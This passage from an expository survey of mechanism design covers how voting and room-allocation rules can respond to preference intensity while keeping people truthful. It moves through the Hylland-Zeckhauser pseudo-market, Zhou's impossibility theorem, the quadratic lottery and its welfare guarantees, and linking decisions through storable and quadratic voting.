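The computer buys the best lottery for the reported preferences, so at fixed prices a false report cannot lead to a better lottery. Lying can help only by changing the prices. Hylland and Zeckhauser give an example in which three people all rank the rooms *a*, *b*, *c*, in that order, and value *b* at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. At the clearing prices, person 1 buys chances of *b* and *c*, and person 3 buys chances of *a* and *c*. Person 2 is indifferent between these two kinds of lottery and takes whatever is left. Person 2's report therefore determines the price of *b* relative to *a*.

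| Person 2's report for *b* | Price of *a* | Price of *b* | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility | Person 3's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.800 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 0.775 | 1.690 | 1.310 | 0.687 | 0.550 | 0.592 |

Overstating makes *b* dearer, so person 1 buys less of it and leaves more for person 2. If person 2 reports *r*, what remains for them is *a* with probability (2 − *r*)/3 and *b* with probability (2*r* − 1)/(3*r*). The true value of this lottery is

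(2 − *r*)/3 + 0.6(2*r* − 1)/(3*r*),

which is highest when *r*² = 0.6, so the best report is about 0.775. Person 2 gives up 0.058 of *a* and receives 0.125 of *b*. That is a price of about 0.46 of *a* for each unit of *b*, and *b* is worth 0.6 to them.

Hylland and Zeckhauser then enlarge the example to 81 people and 27 places in each type of room, with values for *b* of 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and so on down to 0.10. The clearing prices are the same, and the person who values *b* at 0.6 can again move them by changing their report. But the price of *a* can now move only between about 1.86 and 1.89, compared with between about 1.58 and 2 when there were three people.

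The terms of the exchange are also worse. If this person reports 0.61, they give up 0.167 of *a* for 0.273 of *b*, or about 0.61 of *a* for each unit of *b*. They value *b* at 0.6, so they lose slightly. In general, the more people there are for each type of room, the closer the terms a liar can get are to the market price, at which lying gains them nothing. A liar would also need detailed knowledge of the other reports even to know whether their own mattered.

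The argument is convincing for a few hundred students and a dozen houses, but not for three flatmates. It also covers only people who act alone, and Hylland and Zeckhauser mention that a group with identical preferences might gain by lying together. Later designers have accepted mechanisms that are only approximately truthful. According to *How to Use Prices for Efficient Online Matching* (2026), Eric Budish in 2011 proposed a related market for seats on university courses, with nearly equal budgets and no lotteries over seats. When there are many participants, people have little to gain from misreporting.

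### Zhou's theorem

Zhou (1990), in *On a conjecture by Gale about one-sided matching problems*, proved that with three or more people, no rule is strategy-proof and efficient and also gives people with the same utilities the same lottery. The mathematician David Gale had conjectured this in 1987.

For three people, we can see why by showing that the three conditions force any rule to copy the pseudo-market's shares. Suppose again that everyone ranks the rooms in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. Suppose also that one person values *b* at 0.9 and holds chances of both *a* and *c*, while another values *b* at 0.6 and holds a chance of it. If the first person gives the second 0.03 of *a* and 0.01 of *c* for 0.04 of *b*, both gain 0.006. So under an efficient rule, when anyone holds chances of both *a* and *c*, nobody who values *b* less can hold any chance of *b*.

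Three people who all value *b* at 0.6 get the same lottery, worth 1.6/3, or about 0.533. If person 3's value is lowered, person 3 cannot have any chance of *b*. If they did, neither of the others could have both a chance of *a* and a chance of *c*. Those two have identical lotteries, so both would lack *a* or both would lack *c*. Person 3 would then get the missing room for certain, which leaves no chance of *b*. Person 3 must therefore get a mixture of *a* and *c*, whose worth to them is the probability of *a*. That probability must be the same for every value below 0.6, or person 3 would report whichever value made it highest. It must also equal 1.6/3, because otherwise someone with a value of 0.6, or just under it, would gain by lying.

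Next, person 1's value rises to 0.9. Person 1 cannot have a chance of both *a* and *c*, because the others would then have no *b*, and person 1 would have all of it and none of *a* or *c*. Person 1 also cannot have a mixture of *a* and *b*, because it would be worth at least 0.6 to someone whose value is 0.6, and that person would lie to get it. Person 1 must therefore get a mixture of *b* and *c*. By the same reasoning as before, the probability of *b* is 0.533/0.6, or about 0.889. Making the two changes in the opposite order confirms that person 3's share stays the same, and person 2 gets the remainder.

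These shares are the same as in the pseudo-market. The argument works for any middle value above one half, so person 2's report changes the shares as it did in the pseudo-market, and person 2 gains by reporting 0.775. The rule is therefore not strategy-proof. The argument extends to larger groups if we add, for each extra person, a room that they like best and everyone else likes least. An efficient rule must give them that room.

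A similar conflict arises for rules that use only rankings, but only with four or more people. In 2001, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proved that no such rule can then be strategy-proof, treat people with the same ranking equally, and be efficient in the weaker sense of avoiding any waste that rankings can reveal. With three people, random order meets all these conditions. The waste in the room example comes entirely from ignoring how much people like *b*. *Two New Impossibility Results for the Random Assignment Problem* (2020) refines the 2001 theorem.

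### Which condition to give up

Designers who insist on strategy-proofness usually give up efficiency and use random order. If they also want to rule out envy, the available rules are even worse. In *Strategy-proof and Envy-free Mechanisms for House Allocation*, Shende and Purohit (2020) found that no strategy-proof, envy-free rule based on rankings can always give people their favourites, even when everyone has a different one. The best-known rule of this kind gives everybody an equal chance of every room, whatever they report.

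Mixing two rules gives up a little truthfulness and a little efficiency. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2013) uses a truthful rule with some probability and a more efficient one otherwise. For suitable pairs of rules, honesty remains best for people whose utilities for different rooms are far enough apart, a restriction similar to the one in Lederer's voting rules. For some other pairs, even a tiny chance of using the more efficient rule removes this guarantee. Both rules use rankings because Mennle and Seuken consider it difficult, if not impossible, to elicit cardinal preferences without money.

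The remaining option is to treat people unequally. If the college fixes the order in which people choose, the result is efficient and nobody can gain by lying, but the rule ignores how strongly they prefer one room to another. In *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, Heo and Manjunath (2025) examine whether some other unequal rule could take this into account. They prove that for three people and three rooms, an efficient and strategy-proof rule must depend only on rankings if it also satisfies two regularity conditions. The first is that a person who changes their report without changing their own lottery cannot change anyone else's. The second is continuity, which means that a small change in one person's utilities that leaves their ranking the same can cause only a small change in the lotteries.

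The proof again relies on trading. Suppose two people have the same ranking and at least one of them has some chance of *b*. Heo and Manjunath show that each of them must get either a mixture of *a* and *b* or a mixture of *b* and *c*. Everyone with that ranking orders these mixtures the same way, however much they like *b*. They prefer more *a* in the first kind and more *b* in the second, and they like any mixture of the first kind at least as much as any of the second. A truthful rule therefore can't offer different mixtures to people who differ only in intensity, for the same reason that a truthful voting rule without chance can't.

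The conclusion is less restrictive than Hylland's, since a rule for rooms can still use the whole ranking and not only first choices. It is also narrower, because Heo and Manjunath could not extend their proof, which they call "rather involved", to more than three people and leave the larger cases open.

Continuity is the condition most open to question. Heo and Manjunath defend it by arguing that small errors in stating utilities should not have large effects. But a truthful rule can use intensity by letting people choose from a short menu, and the outcome then jumps when someone's preference switches from one item to another. Suppose the college lets person 1 choose between *b* for certain and a coin toss between *a* and *c*, and the other two share what is left equally. Nobody can gain by lying, because person 1 gets what they choose and the others have no influence. In the room example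 person 1 takes *b*, and the three get utilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. But if person 1 valued *b* at 0.4, they would take the coin toss, and the other two would each hold half of a room they value at only 0.2. Person 1 and either of them could both gain if person 1 gave up a mixture of *a* and *c* for some of *b*, but the rule does not allow the trade.

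## Truthful lotteries that respond to intensity, and what they cost

When the college lets person 1 choose between *b* for certain and a coin toss between *a* and *c*, the choice depends on how much person 1 likes *b*, and person 1 gains nothing by lying. A group that must choose one option for everybody can use the same method, and its members then have no reason to misstate how strongly they feel, even without payments. But the method violates unanimity, because an option that everyone ranks first will sometimes lose.

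### The menu principle

Suppose everyone's report is fixed except one person's. Each report this person could send leads to some lottery, and these lotteries form the person's menu. Under a strategy-proof rule, an honest report must lead to the person's favourite lottery on the menu, because otherwise they could do better by sending a different report. Conversely, if a rule always gives people their favourite lottery from a menu they cannot change, nobody can gain by lying. So a rule is strategy-proof exactly when each person in effect chooses from a menu that only other people's reports can change.

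Under a random dictatorship of 100 people with equal chances, the other 99 ballots determine 99% of the probability. A voter's menu contains one lottery for each option, and choosing a lottery adds the remaining 1% to its option. Everyone with the same favourite chooses the same lottery, so the choice reveals only their favourite. In a majority vote between two options, the menu has two items if one ballot can change the result, and otherwise only one.

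Whether intensity matters depends on which lotteries are on the menu. When one person decides alone, unanimity means that their favourite is certain to win, so the menu must include every option for certain. Someone with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 will take *a* for certain, because every other lottery is worth less than 1, and adding more lotteries to the menu makes no difference. To learn anything about the second choice, the designer has to take the certain outcomes off the menu.

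### A round menu for one person

One menu that works consists of all the lotteries within a fixed distance of equal chances. The distance between two lotteries is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their probabilities. Let the limit be 0.3. The person with utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c* then finds the best lottery as follows:

1. Subtract the average utility, 0.533, from each utility. This gives 0.467, 0.067 and −0.533.
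2. Shrink these numbers in proportion until their distance from zero is 0.3. This gives 0.197, 0.028 and −0.225.
3. Add them to the equal chances of 1/3. The lottery is about 0.53 for *a*, 0.36 for *b* and 0.11 for *c*.

Reporting a different utility for *b* leads to a different lottery. The table shows four possible reports and the expected utility of each for someone whose true utility for *b* is 0.6.

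| Reported utility for *b* | Chance of *a* | Chance of *b* | Chance of *c* | Value if the true utility is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.577 | 0.231 | 0.192 | 0.716 |
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.530 | 0.361 | 0.109 | 0.747 |
| 0.7 | 0.512 | 0.388 | 0.099 | 0.746 |
| 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.436 | 0.089 | 0.736 |

Doubling all the figures, or adding the same amount to each, changes nothing after step 2, so people can't gain influence by inflating all their numbers this way. A round menu has no flat sides, so each person has only one best lottery, and no corners, so people whose utilities differ by more than scale or an added constant choose different lotteries.

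Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, call a rule for one person truthful dominant if the true utilities, apart from their units, are the only report that maximizes the person's expected utility. The round menu is truthful dominant. A random dictatorship is not, because although honesty never hurts a voter, a voter who makes up everything below their true first choice does just as well.

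The lottery lets the person express the strength of their preferences, but it is worth only 0.747 to them, while simply choosing *a* would be worth 1. Their favourite loses nearly half the time and their worst option wins 11% of the time. The incentive to be accurate is also small, since claiming 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers the lottery's value to them by only about 0.001. Someone who has to think hard to find their true utility may not bother.

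### The quadratic lottery

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, use a rule of Feige and Tennenholtz's that they name the quadratic lottery. It draws one voter at random and looks at that voter's report *r* for their second choice, on a scale where the best option is 1 and the worst is 0. The three options then win with these probabilities:

- first choice: (4 − *r*²)/6
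- second choice: (1 + 2*r*)/6
- last choice: (1 − *r*)²/6

If the voter's true utility for the second choice is *x*, the lottery is worth

(4 + *x* + *x*² − (*r* − *x*)²)/6

to them. The report affects only the last term, which is zero for an honest report and negative for any other.

If the couple choosing a restaurant use this rule and value the English restaurant at 0.4 and 0.7, it wins with probability 0.35. Their combined utility is then 1.035, compared with 1 for a coin flip between their favourites. When the two values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their combined utility averages about 1.028. Honest use of the adding-up rule would give 1.167, so the quadratic lottery achieves a sixth of the possible gain over the coin flip. The adding-up rule with exaggerated reports achieves three quarters of that gain, but it depends on the couple knowing that their rankings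 are opposite. The quadratic lottery is truthful whatever they prefer, but if both like the Italian restaurant best, it chooses that restaurant only between a half and two thirds of the time.

### What is known about truthful rules

The theory of one-person rules is essentially complete. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) places responsive lotteries in a general model that also covers auctions and rewards for forecasters. Each lottery on the menu gives the person an expected utility that is a straight-line function of their utilities. An honest person gets the highest of these lines at each point, so the graph of their expected utility can bend upwards but never downwards. The slopes of this graph are the probabilities. In the quadratic lottery, an honest person's expected utility is (4 + *x* + *x*²)/6, and its slope, (1 + 2*x*)/6, is the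 probability of the second choice. Any other function whose graph never bends downwards also gives a truthful rule, as long as the probabilities are never negative and add up to 1.

With several people, the results cover only particular kinds of rule. Gibbard's 1977 result covers rules that use ranked ballots, his 1978 result covers rules with finitely many messages of any kind, and Hylland's covers rules that satisfy unanimity. According to *Hybrid social choice* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2018), Xavier Freixas designed a class of truthful rules in 1984 that includes every rule whose probabilities vary smoothly with the reports, at least within certain ranges of utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen credit him with an example in which a cardinal rule gives a better result than any ordinal one and leaves nobody worse off.

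In 1998 Salvador Barberà, Anna Bogomolnaia and Hans van der Stel showed that many interesting truthful rules lie outside Freixas's class. They also broadened Gibbard's idea of a duple rule, which in his 1977 theorem chooses between two fixed options, so that such a rule could respond to utilities. For example, a group could take a majority vote between two fixed lotteries, such as *b* for certain and a coin flip between *a* and *c*. Each voter supports the lottery that is worth more to them, so the result depends on how many value *b* at more than the average of *a* and *c*. Nobody can gain by lying, and every ballot can affect the result, unlike under a rule that draws one voter and uses only that voter's ballot.

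Allowing more and more finely spaced messages does not extend Gibbard's 1978 theorem to the general case. Someone whose exact utilities are not among the permitted messages may find that the best nearby message depends on what other people send. The rule with finitely many messages is then not straightforward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found it surprising that nobody had characterized the truthful cardinal rules for unrestricted preferences, and Caragiannis and colleagues still described a general characterization as elusive.

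### Measuring the loss of welfare

Even without a full list of the truthful rules, we can ask how good their results can be. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen rescale each voter's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and add them up for each option. A rule's approximation ratio is its expected total as a share of the best option's total, for the combination of utilities where that share is lowest. Majority vote has a ratio of 1 with two options, and score voting would have a ratio of 1 with any number of options if everyone were honest.

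The table shows their results for three options and a large number of voters.

| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| Choose an option at random | 1/3 |
| Choose a random voter's favourite | about 1/2 |
| Draw two options and take a majority vote | about 1/2 |
| Best rule that draws one voter and uses only the ranking | between 0.610 and 0.611 |
| Best rule that uses only rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
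| Quadratic lottery | 0.618 |
| Quadratic lottery with probability 0.71, otherwise a random voter's favourite | above 0.660 |

The last rule guarantees more than any truthful rule based on rankings can, so using intensity helps even under the strictest standard of truthfulness. An example with three voters shows why. Their rankings are *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. An ordinal rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike must give each option a chance of 1/3. Suppose the first two voters care only about their favourites, while the third values *a* almost as much as *c*. Option *a* then has a total value of about 2 and the others about 1 each, so equal chances achieve about two thirds of the best total. The quadratic lottery gives *a* a probability of about 4/9 and achieves about 72%.

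Combining the quadratic lottery with random dictatorship helps because the two rules do badly in different situations. If half the voters like *b* best, the other half like *c* best, and all of them value *a* at nearly 1, random dictatorship never chooses *a* and achieves only half of the best total. The quadratic lottery chooses *a* half the time and achieves three quarters. The quadratic lottery does worst when about 75% of the voters care only about *a* and the rest are split evenly between those who care only about *b* and those who care only about *c*. It then chooses *a*, the best option, only 54% of the time.

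With three options, any truthful rule that draws one voter can guarantee at most 0.75 of the highest possible total value. Suppose there are two voters, one who likes *b* best and one who likes *c* best. Each values their favourite at 1, *a* at nearly 1 and the remaining option at 0. A truthful rule that treats the options alike cannot give *a* a better chance than the drawn voter's favourite, because that voter would then swap the two on their ballot. Option *a* therefore wins at most half the time. Its total value is nearly 2 and the others have 1 each, so the rule secures at most about 1.5 out of 2.

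For truthful rules of every kind, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove only that the ratio is below 0.94. Three voters value the options as follows:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

To reach 94% of 2.3, a rule must choose *a* with a probability of at least 0.54, which leaves voter 1 with at most 0.838. If voter 1 claims that *a* is worth almost nothing, the totals become 1.6, 2 and 1. To reach 94% of 2, the rule must then favour *b* enough that voter 1 gets at least 0.88, so voter 1 gains by lying. The gap between 0.66 and 0.94 is wide, and these results don't show how much a better cardinal rule could gain.

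### When there are many options

All the guarantees get worse as the number of options, *m*, grows. Choosing an option at random guarantees, on average, at least 1/*m* of the highest total. Each voter gives their favorite option a full point, so the average total is at least the number of voters divided by *m*, and no total can exceed the number of voters. In the worst case, random dictatorship improves on this by at most a constant factor. Drawing two options for a majority vote is worse, with a guarantee proportional to 1/*m*².

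Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on this with a rule that uses only rankings. Three quarters of the time it chooses an option at random. Otherwise it draws a voter and chooses at random among that voter's top √*m* options. The guarantee is 0.37/*m*^(3/4), and the argument for it has three cases. If even the best option has a low total, a random choice is not much worse. If voters like many options, a random choice is likely to be one of them. Otherwise, the best option has a high total but most voters like only a few options, so many voters rank it near the top and the rule has a fair chance of choosing it.

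With 10,000 options, this guarantees 0.037% of the best total, compared with 0.01% for a purely random choice. With fewer than about 54 options, the random choice has the better guarantee. The result therefore describes how fast the loss grows as options are added, and it doesn't help a committee choosing among five proposals.

A variant of the earlier example, where everyone had the same second choice, shows why rankings cannot do much better. There are 1,000 ordinary options and one shared option. Each of 1,000 voters cares about a single ordinary option, different for each voter, and ranks the shared option last. Another 100 voters each like ten ordinary options, with no overlap between voters, and rank the shared option eleventh but value it almost as highly. The shared option has a total value of about 100, and every other option about 2.

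Suppose the rule draws a voter at random, with equal chances, and treats the options alike. It draws one of the 100 voters only one time in eleven. Even then, the shared option wins with probability at most 1/11, because it is in eleventh place and cannot have a better chance than any of the ten options above it. So it wins less than 1% of the time, and the group gets about 3% of the best total. Drawing two options for a majority vote would include the shared one even less often. For large *m*, this kind of example shows that neither ordinal rules nor rules that draw one voter can guarantee a larger share of the best total than a constant divided by *m*^(2/3).

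In a 2014 working manuscript, Anthony Sinya Lee stated that a rule based on each voter's top *m*^(1/3) options reaches this limit. So when there are many options, reading utilities from a single voter's ballot can improve on rankings by at most a constant factor. The advantage of cardinal rules with three options is also a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open whether a cardinal rule that combines several ballots could do better.

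They used a result about private goods to find a stronger limit when voters may be indifferent between options. Allocating rooms amounts to a vote in which people are indifferent between many of the options. Truthful rules for allocating rooms lose more welfare as the number of people grows, so truthful voting rules must too. When there are vastly more options than voters, the guaranteed share shrinks towards zero at least as fast as log log *m* divided by log *m*.

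Payments by some participants can recover part of the loss. Caragiannis and colleagues consider a choice between selling to one of two bidders and not selling, where the bidders can pay but an expert, who also cares about the result, cannot. They measure welfare by adding the expert's utility, from 0 to 1, to the winning bid as a share of the highest bid. Rules that use only the order of the bids and the expert's ranking guarantee at most 67% of the best welfare. Using the expert's intensities alone raises this guarantee to 73%, and using the bids alone raises it to 74%. A rule that always sells, and uses the exact bids together with one yes-or-no fact about the expert's preferences, guarantees 80%. No truthful rule can guarantee more than 88%.

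These percentages are worst cases, and a rule with a poor guarantee may do well on the preferences people usually have. They also depend on rescaling everyone's utilities before adding them up. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen accept that the rescaling is arguably arbitrary, but defend it by arguing that score voting is meant to elect the option with the highest total of rescaled utilities.

### Honesty for some utilities only

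A group that cannot accept such lotteries could keep unanimity and require strategy-proofness only for voters whose utilities meet certain conditions, as Lederer does. His rules use only rankings, but each can also work as a cardinal rule by reading voters' rankings from their scores. That cardinal rule is strategy-proof if the voters' utilities meet his conditions.

The assumption has to be stronger if the rule is to be more decisive. Take his rule that elects an option when all but *k* voters rank it first. Suppose a voter values their favourite at 1, their second choice at *x* and their worst option at 0, and the second choice is one vote short of winning outright. If the other *k* voters support the worst option, an honest ballot leads to a random dictatorship and is worth

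(1 + (*n* − *k* − 1)*x*)/*n*,

where *n* is the number of voters. Switching to the second choice is worth *x*. Honesty is best only if *x* is at most 1/(*k* + 1). For a single dissenter this is the limit of one half found earlier, but if the rule is to overrule ten dissenters, the limit is one eleventh.

Lederer's other rule always elects an option that a majority ranks first. However many people vote, honesty is best for voters who like their second choice no more than an option drawn at random from the whole list. On a scale where the favourite is worth 1 and the last choice 0, the second choice can therefore be worth at most 0.5 with three options, and at most 1/9 with ten options if the other eight are worth nothing. Lederer proves that no rule based only on how many voters put each option in each position can always elect a majority's favourite and keep honesty best under much weaker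 conditions.

Rules that also consider which voter submitted which ranking can sometimes relax these limits. For four voters and three options, Lederer used a computer to find a rule that always elects an option ranked first by three voters and is truthful for anyone who values their second choice between 1/3 and 2/3. He sees little value in such rules for larger groups because they would be hard to describe.

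In Laslier's model, strategic approval voting chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Lederer proves that no truthful rule can do this with four or more options and nearly any number of voters above four, even if everyone with the same ranking has the same known utilities. With three options, a truthful rule can do it only if the second choice is worth exactly 0.5. That rule chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each option a chance of 1/3.

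Truthful voting depends on the value being exactly 0.5, because only then is the three-way draw worth the same as the second choice. A voter who values their second choice at 0.6 gets 0.533 from the draw and would sometimes vote falsely to make the second choice the Condorcet winner. A voter who values it at 0.4 gets 0.467 from the draw and would sometimes vote falsely to prevent the second choice from winning.

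## Limiting strong votes across many decisions, 2002 onwards

All these rules treat each decision separately. If the same people face many decisions, the group can limit how many times each person may claim to care strongly. Each strong claim leaves the person with fewer for the other decisions. Like the artificial money in Hylland and Zeckhauser's room market, the claims have no outside use, so people have a reason to save them for the decisions that matter most to them.

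### Two people and two questions

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2004; shorter journal version, 2007) begins with two people who must answer a yes-or-no question. Each favours yes or no, and getting their way is worth either 1 or 2 to them. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither person knows the other's. Ideally, whoever cares more would win a disagreement, and a coin toss would decide if both care equally. Over many disagreements, both would gain, because each would lose some worth 1 to them and win more of those worth 2.

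If the group asks them how much they care, both will always claim 2, so a coin toss will decide every disagreement. When one of them cares more, the toss will go against that person half the time.

Now suppose they face two such questions, and their values for one are independent of their values for the other. The linked rule works as follows:

1. Each person answers yes or no to both questions.
2. Each person marks exactly one question as the one they care about more.
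3. If the two agree on a question, their shared answer stands. If they disagree and only one of them has marked the question, that person wins. Otherwise a coin decides.

Suppose person 1 values the first question at 2 and the second at 1. When the two people disagree on a question, marking it raises person 1's chance of winning by one half, from 0 to 1/2 if person 2 has marked the same question and from 1/2 to 1 if not. That increase is worth 1 on the first question and 0.5 on the second. Person 1 doesn't know which question person 2 will dispute, so person 1 does best by honestly marking the first.

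Someone who cares equally about both questions still has to mark one, and picks it at random. These random marks cause the remaining errors. Suppose two people disagree on one question and one of them cares more about it. If each values the other question differently from this one, both marks are accurate and the person who cares more wins. If only one of them values the two questions equally, that person's mark is random. Half the time the marks then don't show who cares more, and the coin toss that decides is wrong in half of those cases, so the chance of an error is 1/4. If both value the questions equally, the chance is 1/2. Either person could be the one with equal values in the second case, so there are four equally likely cases. The average is (0 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2)/4 = 1/4, half the error rate of separate votes.

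### Why the loss shrinks as decisions accumulate

Each person marks exactly half of the *K* questions as ones they care strongly about, because people in this example care strongly half the time. Few people will feel strongly about exactly half, so most have to misreport some. With 100 questions, a person must misreport about 4 on average, or 4%. With 10,000 questions, the average is about 40, or 0.4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, and that the loss of welfare shrinks at least as fast.

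Large numbers of decisions alone would not make people honest, since someone could still cast their strong votes on the wrong questions. People don't do this because the target rule is ex ante efficient, meaning that no other rule would give someone a higher expected utility and nobody a lower one. Suppose a person could gain on average by swapping their strong and weak reports between questions. The swap would make no difference to the others, because the swapped reports have the same frequencies as honest ones. A rule with the swap built in would then benefit one person at nobody's expense, which is impossible if the original rule was efficient.

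Jackson and Sonnenschein extend the method to any finite number of people and options. Each person reports utilities for every decision and must report each possible set of utilities as often as its known probability implies. The group then applies the target rule to the reports. There is always an equilibrium in which people are nearly honest, and as the number of decisions grows, every equilibrium gives them nearly the utilities they would get if everyone were honest.

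An honest person also gets nearly the target utility without having to predict what the other person will do. Suppose person 2 ignores their own feelings and marks the first 50 of 100 questions. Person 1's strong feelings are equally likely to fall in either half, so person 2 will have marked about half of the questions person 1 feels strongly about, as an honest person 2 would. With three or more people, several could coordinate their reports, so the rule also checks whether the reports look independent and replaces suspicious ones with random ones.

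Linking just a few decisions can bring large gains. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, two people each value an object at 1 or 10 with equal probability, and the group wants to give it to whoever values it more. A coin toss yields an average value of 5.50 per object, and the ideal rule yields 7.75. The best linked rule yields 7.19 with two objects and 7.50 with four.

The journal version of the theorem claimed that people would lie as rarely as their quota allows. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, corrected this with an example of one person making three decisions, retold here with restaurants. Someone who is equally likely to want Italian, English or Chinese food each evening must name each restaurant once over three evenings. If they want Italian twice and then English, they can meet the quota with one lie by naming the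 Chinese restaurant on the second evening. But suppose the food they want is worth 1 to them. When they want Italian, English food is worth 0.8 and Chinese food 0, and when they want English, Chinese food is worth 0.5. Naming the English restaurant on the second evening and the Chinese one on the third takes two lies but yields 1.3 over those evenings instead of 1. Ball and colleagues prove that such chains of lies have a limited length, so the share of lies still vanishes as the number of decisions grows, and the theorem holds with a looser bound.

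### What the theorem assumes

The designer has to know how often people feel strongly. If people care strongly about one question in ten but have to mark half of them, most of their marks go to questions they hardly care about. For yes-or-no questions, Jackson and Sonnenschein propose a version that needs less information. Each person ranks the questions by importance, and when people disagree on a question, whoever ranked it higher decides it. This works however often people feel strongly, as long as they feel as strongly about yes as about no.

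Linking decisions also helps only if each person's feelings vary from one decision to another. Someone who feels the same about every question has nothing to trade. At the other extreme, if everyone always cares strongly about exactly one question in each pair, linking two questions is enough to reach the ideal result.

The theorem concerns many copies of the same problem. A varied agenda can still work if it is long enough to contain many decisions of each kind. But Jackson and Sonnenschein write that they know little about what linking a few dissimilar decisions can achieve. When the decisions come one after another, people must also care enough about the later ones, or they will use up their strong claims early.

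### Votes that people can save

Alessandra Casella proposed a simpler scheme in *Storable Votes* (2002). Members of a committee that meets regularly may save votes from one meeting and cast them at a later one, and the side with more votes wins. Her model for such a committee was the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which in her account met every month to decide whether to change interest rates. She found that the scheme is generally not fully efficient, but typically improves on ordinary voting if the committee is large enough, its members are not too polarized, or they vote on enough decisions.

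Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested the scheme in *An experimental study of storable votes* (2006) with 182 students in 13 sessions at Caltech and UCLA. In each round, a computer put the students into groups of two, three or six, and each group voted on two or three proposals in turn. For each proposal, every student privately received a value between −100 and 100, where a negative value meant they opposed it. Students earned the size of that value if the vote went their way and nothing otherwise. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals, and had to decide how many bonus votes to cast on each proposal before learning their values for later ones. Nearly all sessions lasted 30 rounds.

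Storable votes produced an average gain over ordinary voting of 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but groups of three did 3% worse. These results closely matched the theory. Ordinary voting does badly with two people because every disagreement ends in a coin toss. Three people cannot tie under ordinary voting, and storable votes add a risk. If two members spend all their bonus votes on the first of two proposals, a third who saved theirs can outvote them three to two on the second, even if that member barely cares about it.

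The students did not have to calculate the equilibrium to get these results. Almost all of them cast more votes when their values were higher, with a few slips, but the values at which they switched varied from person to person. With two voters and two proposals, the best strategy is to cast one vote on the first proposal if its value is below 50, and all three if it is above. The most common pattern was to cast one vote at low values, two at middling values and three at high ones. If both voters did this with the right thresholds, they would achieve 44% of the possible gain over random decisions, compared with 37% in equilibrium. The experiment is good evidence that people can use such votes sensibly, but weaker evidence about real committees, because the computer drew every value independently from the same range, as the theory requires.

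### Spreading votes over a known agenda

In Hortala-Vallve's *Qualitative voting* (2012), people know all the issues in advance and divide a fixed number of votes among them. Suppose 51 of 100 people mildly favour three proposals, while the other 49 oppose all three and care mostly about the first. Under ordinary voting, the 49 lose on all three. If everyone has three votes and the majority spreads its votes evenly, the 49 can defeat the first proposal by 147 to 51 by putting all their votes on it. The majority could save that proposal by putting all 153 of its votes on it, but would then have none left for the other two. Hortala-Vallve's thesis, *Strategic agents in voting games*, shows that with two voters, two issues and independent, uniformly distributed intensities, the scheme is better for both voters than majority rule and achieves the best result that any incentive-compatible rule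 can. The same holds for three voters if their values for the issues differ enough.

When each extra vote on an issue uses up the same amount of a voter's budget, people may have a reason to concentrate their votes. Suppose someone has ten votes, values winning on one issue at 4 and on another at 3, and thinks each extra vote is equally likely to matter on either. They should put all ten votes on the first issue, for the same reason that a strategic voter gives only top and bottom scores.

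Quadratic voting removes this incentive by making each further vote on an issue use more credits than the last. Each person gets a limited number of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² of them. With 100 credits, the same person does best to cast eight votes on the first issue and six on the second, which uses 64 + 36 credits. The votes are in the ratio 4 to 3, the same as the strengths of preference. The credit limit works like the round menu of lotteries in the previous section.

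The ratio is accurate only if a vote is equally likely to change the result on both issues. If a vote is twice as likely to change the result on the second issue, the person should act as if their strength of preference on it were 6, casting about 5.5 votes on the first issue and 8.3 on the second. Quadratic voting lets people show intermediate strengths of preference, but their votes still depend on what they expect others to do.

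Casella and Sanchez, in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, compared the two schemes using two samples of California residents and four initiatives prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. They resampled the data to simulate 10,000 sets of elections for each sample. Both schemes let minorities win some contests and gave higher expected welfare than majority voting. Quadratic voting produced more minority victories and higher average welfare, but also more victories in which the minority gained less than the majority lost. The earlier *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used field data to estimate the effect of giving each voter one bonus vote. When minority preferences were particularly intense, the minority had a 15% to 30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it did, total welfare had an 85% to 95% chance of rising.

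### Why Hylland's theorem still holds

Several decisions taken together amount to one choice among bundles. Two yes-or-no questions, for example, make four bundles. The rule with one mark per person satisfies unanimity, because two people who like the same bundle best will get it. It also responds to intensity and is not a random dictatorship, even though Hylland's theorem might seem to apply to a choice among bundles.

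This is possible mainly because the rule is not strategy-proof. Suppose again that person 1 values the first question at 2 and the second at 1, but now knows that person 2 agrees about the first and disagrees about the second. Marking the first question would gain nothing, while marking the second would add one half to person 1's chance of winning it. Marking the first is best only on average, when person 1 cannot tell where they will disagree. The mechanisms in this section are therefore designed for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which each person's strategy is best given what they expect from the others.

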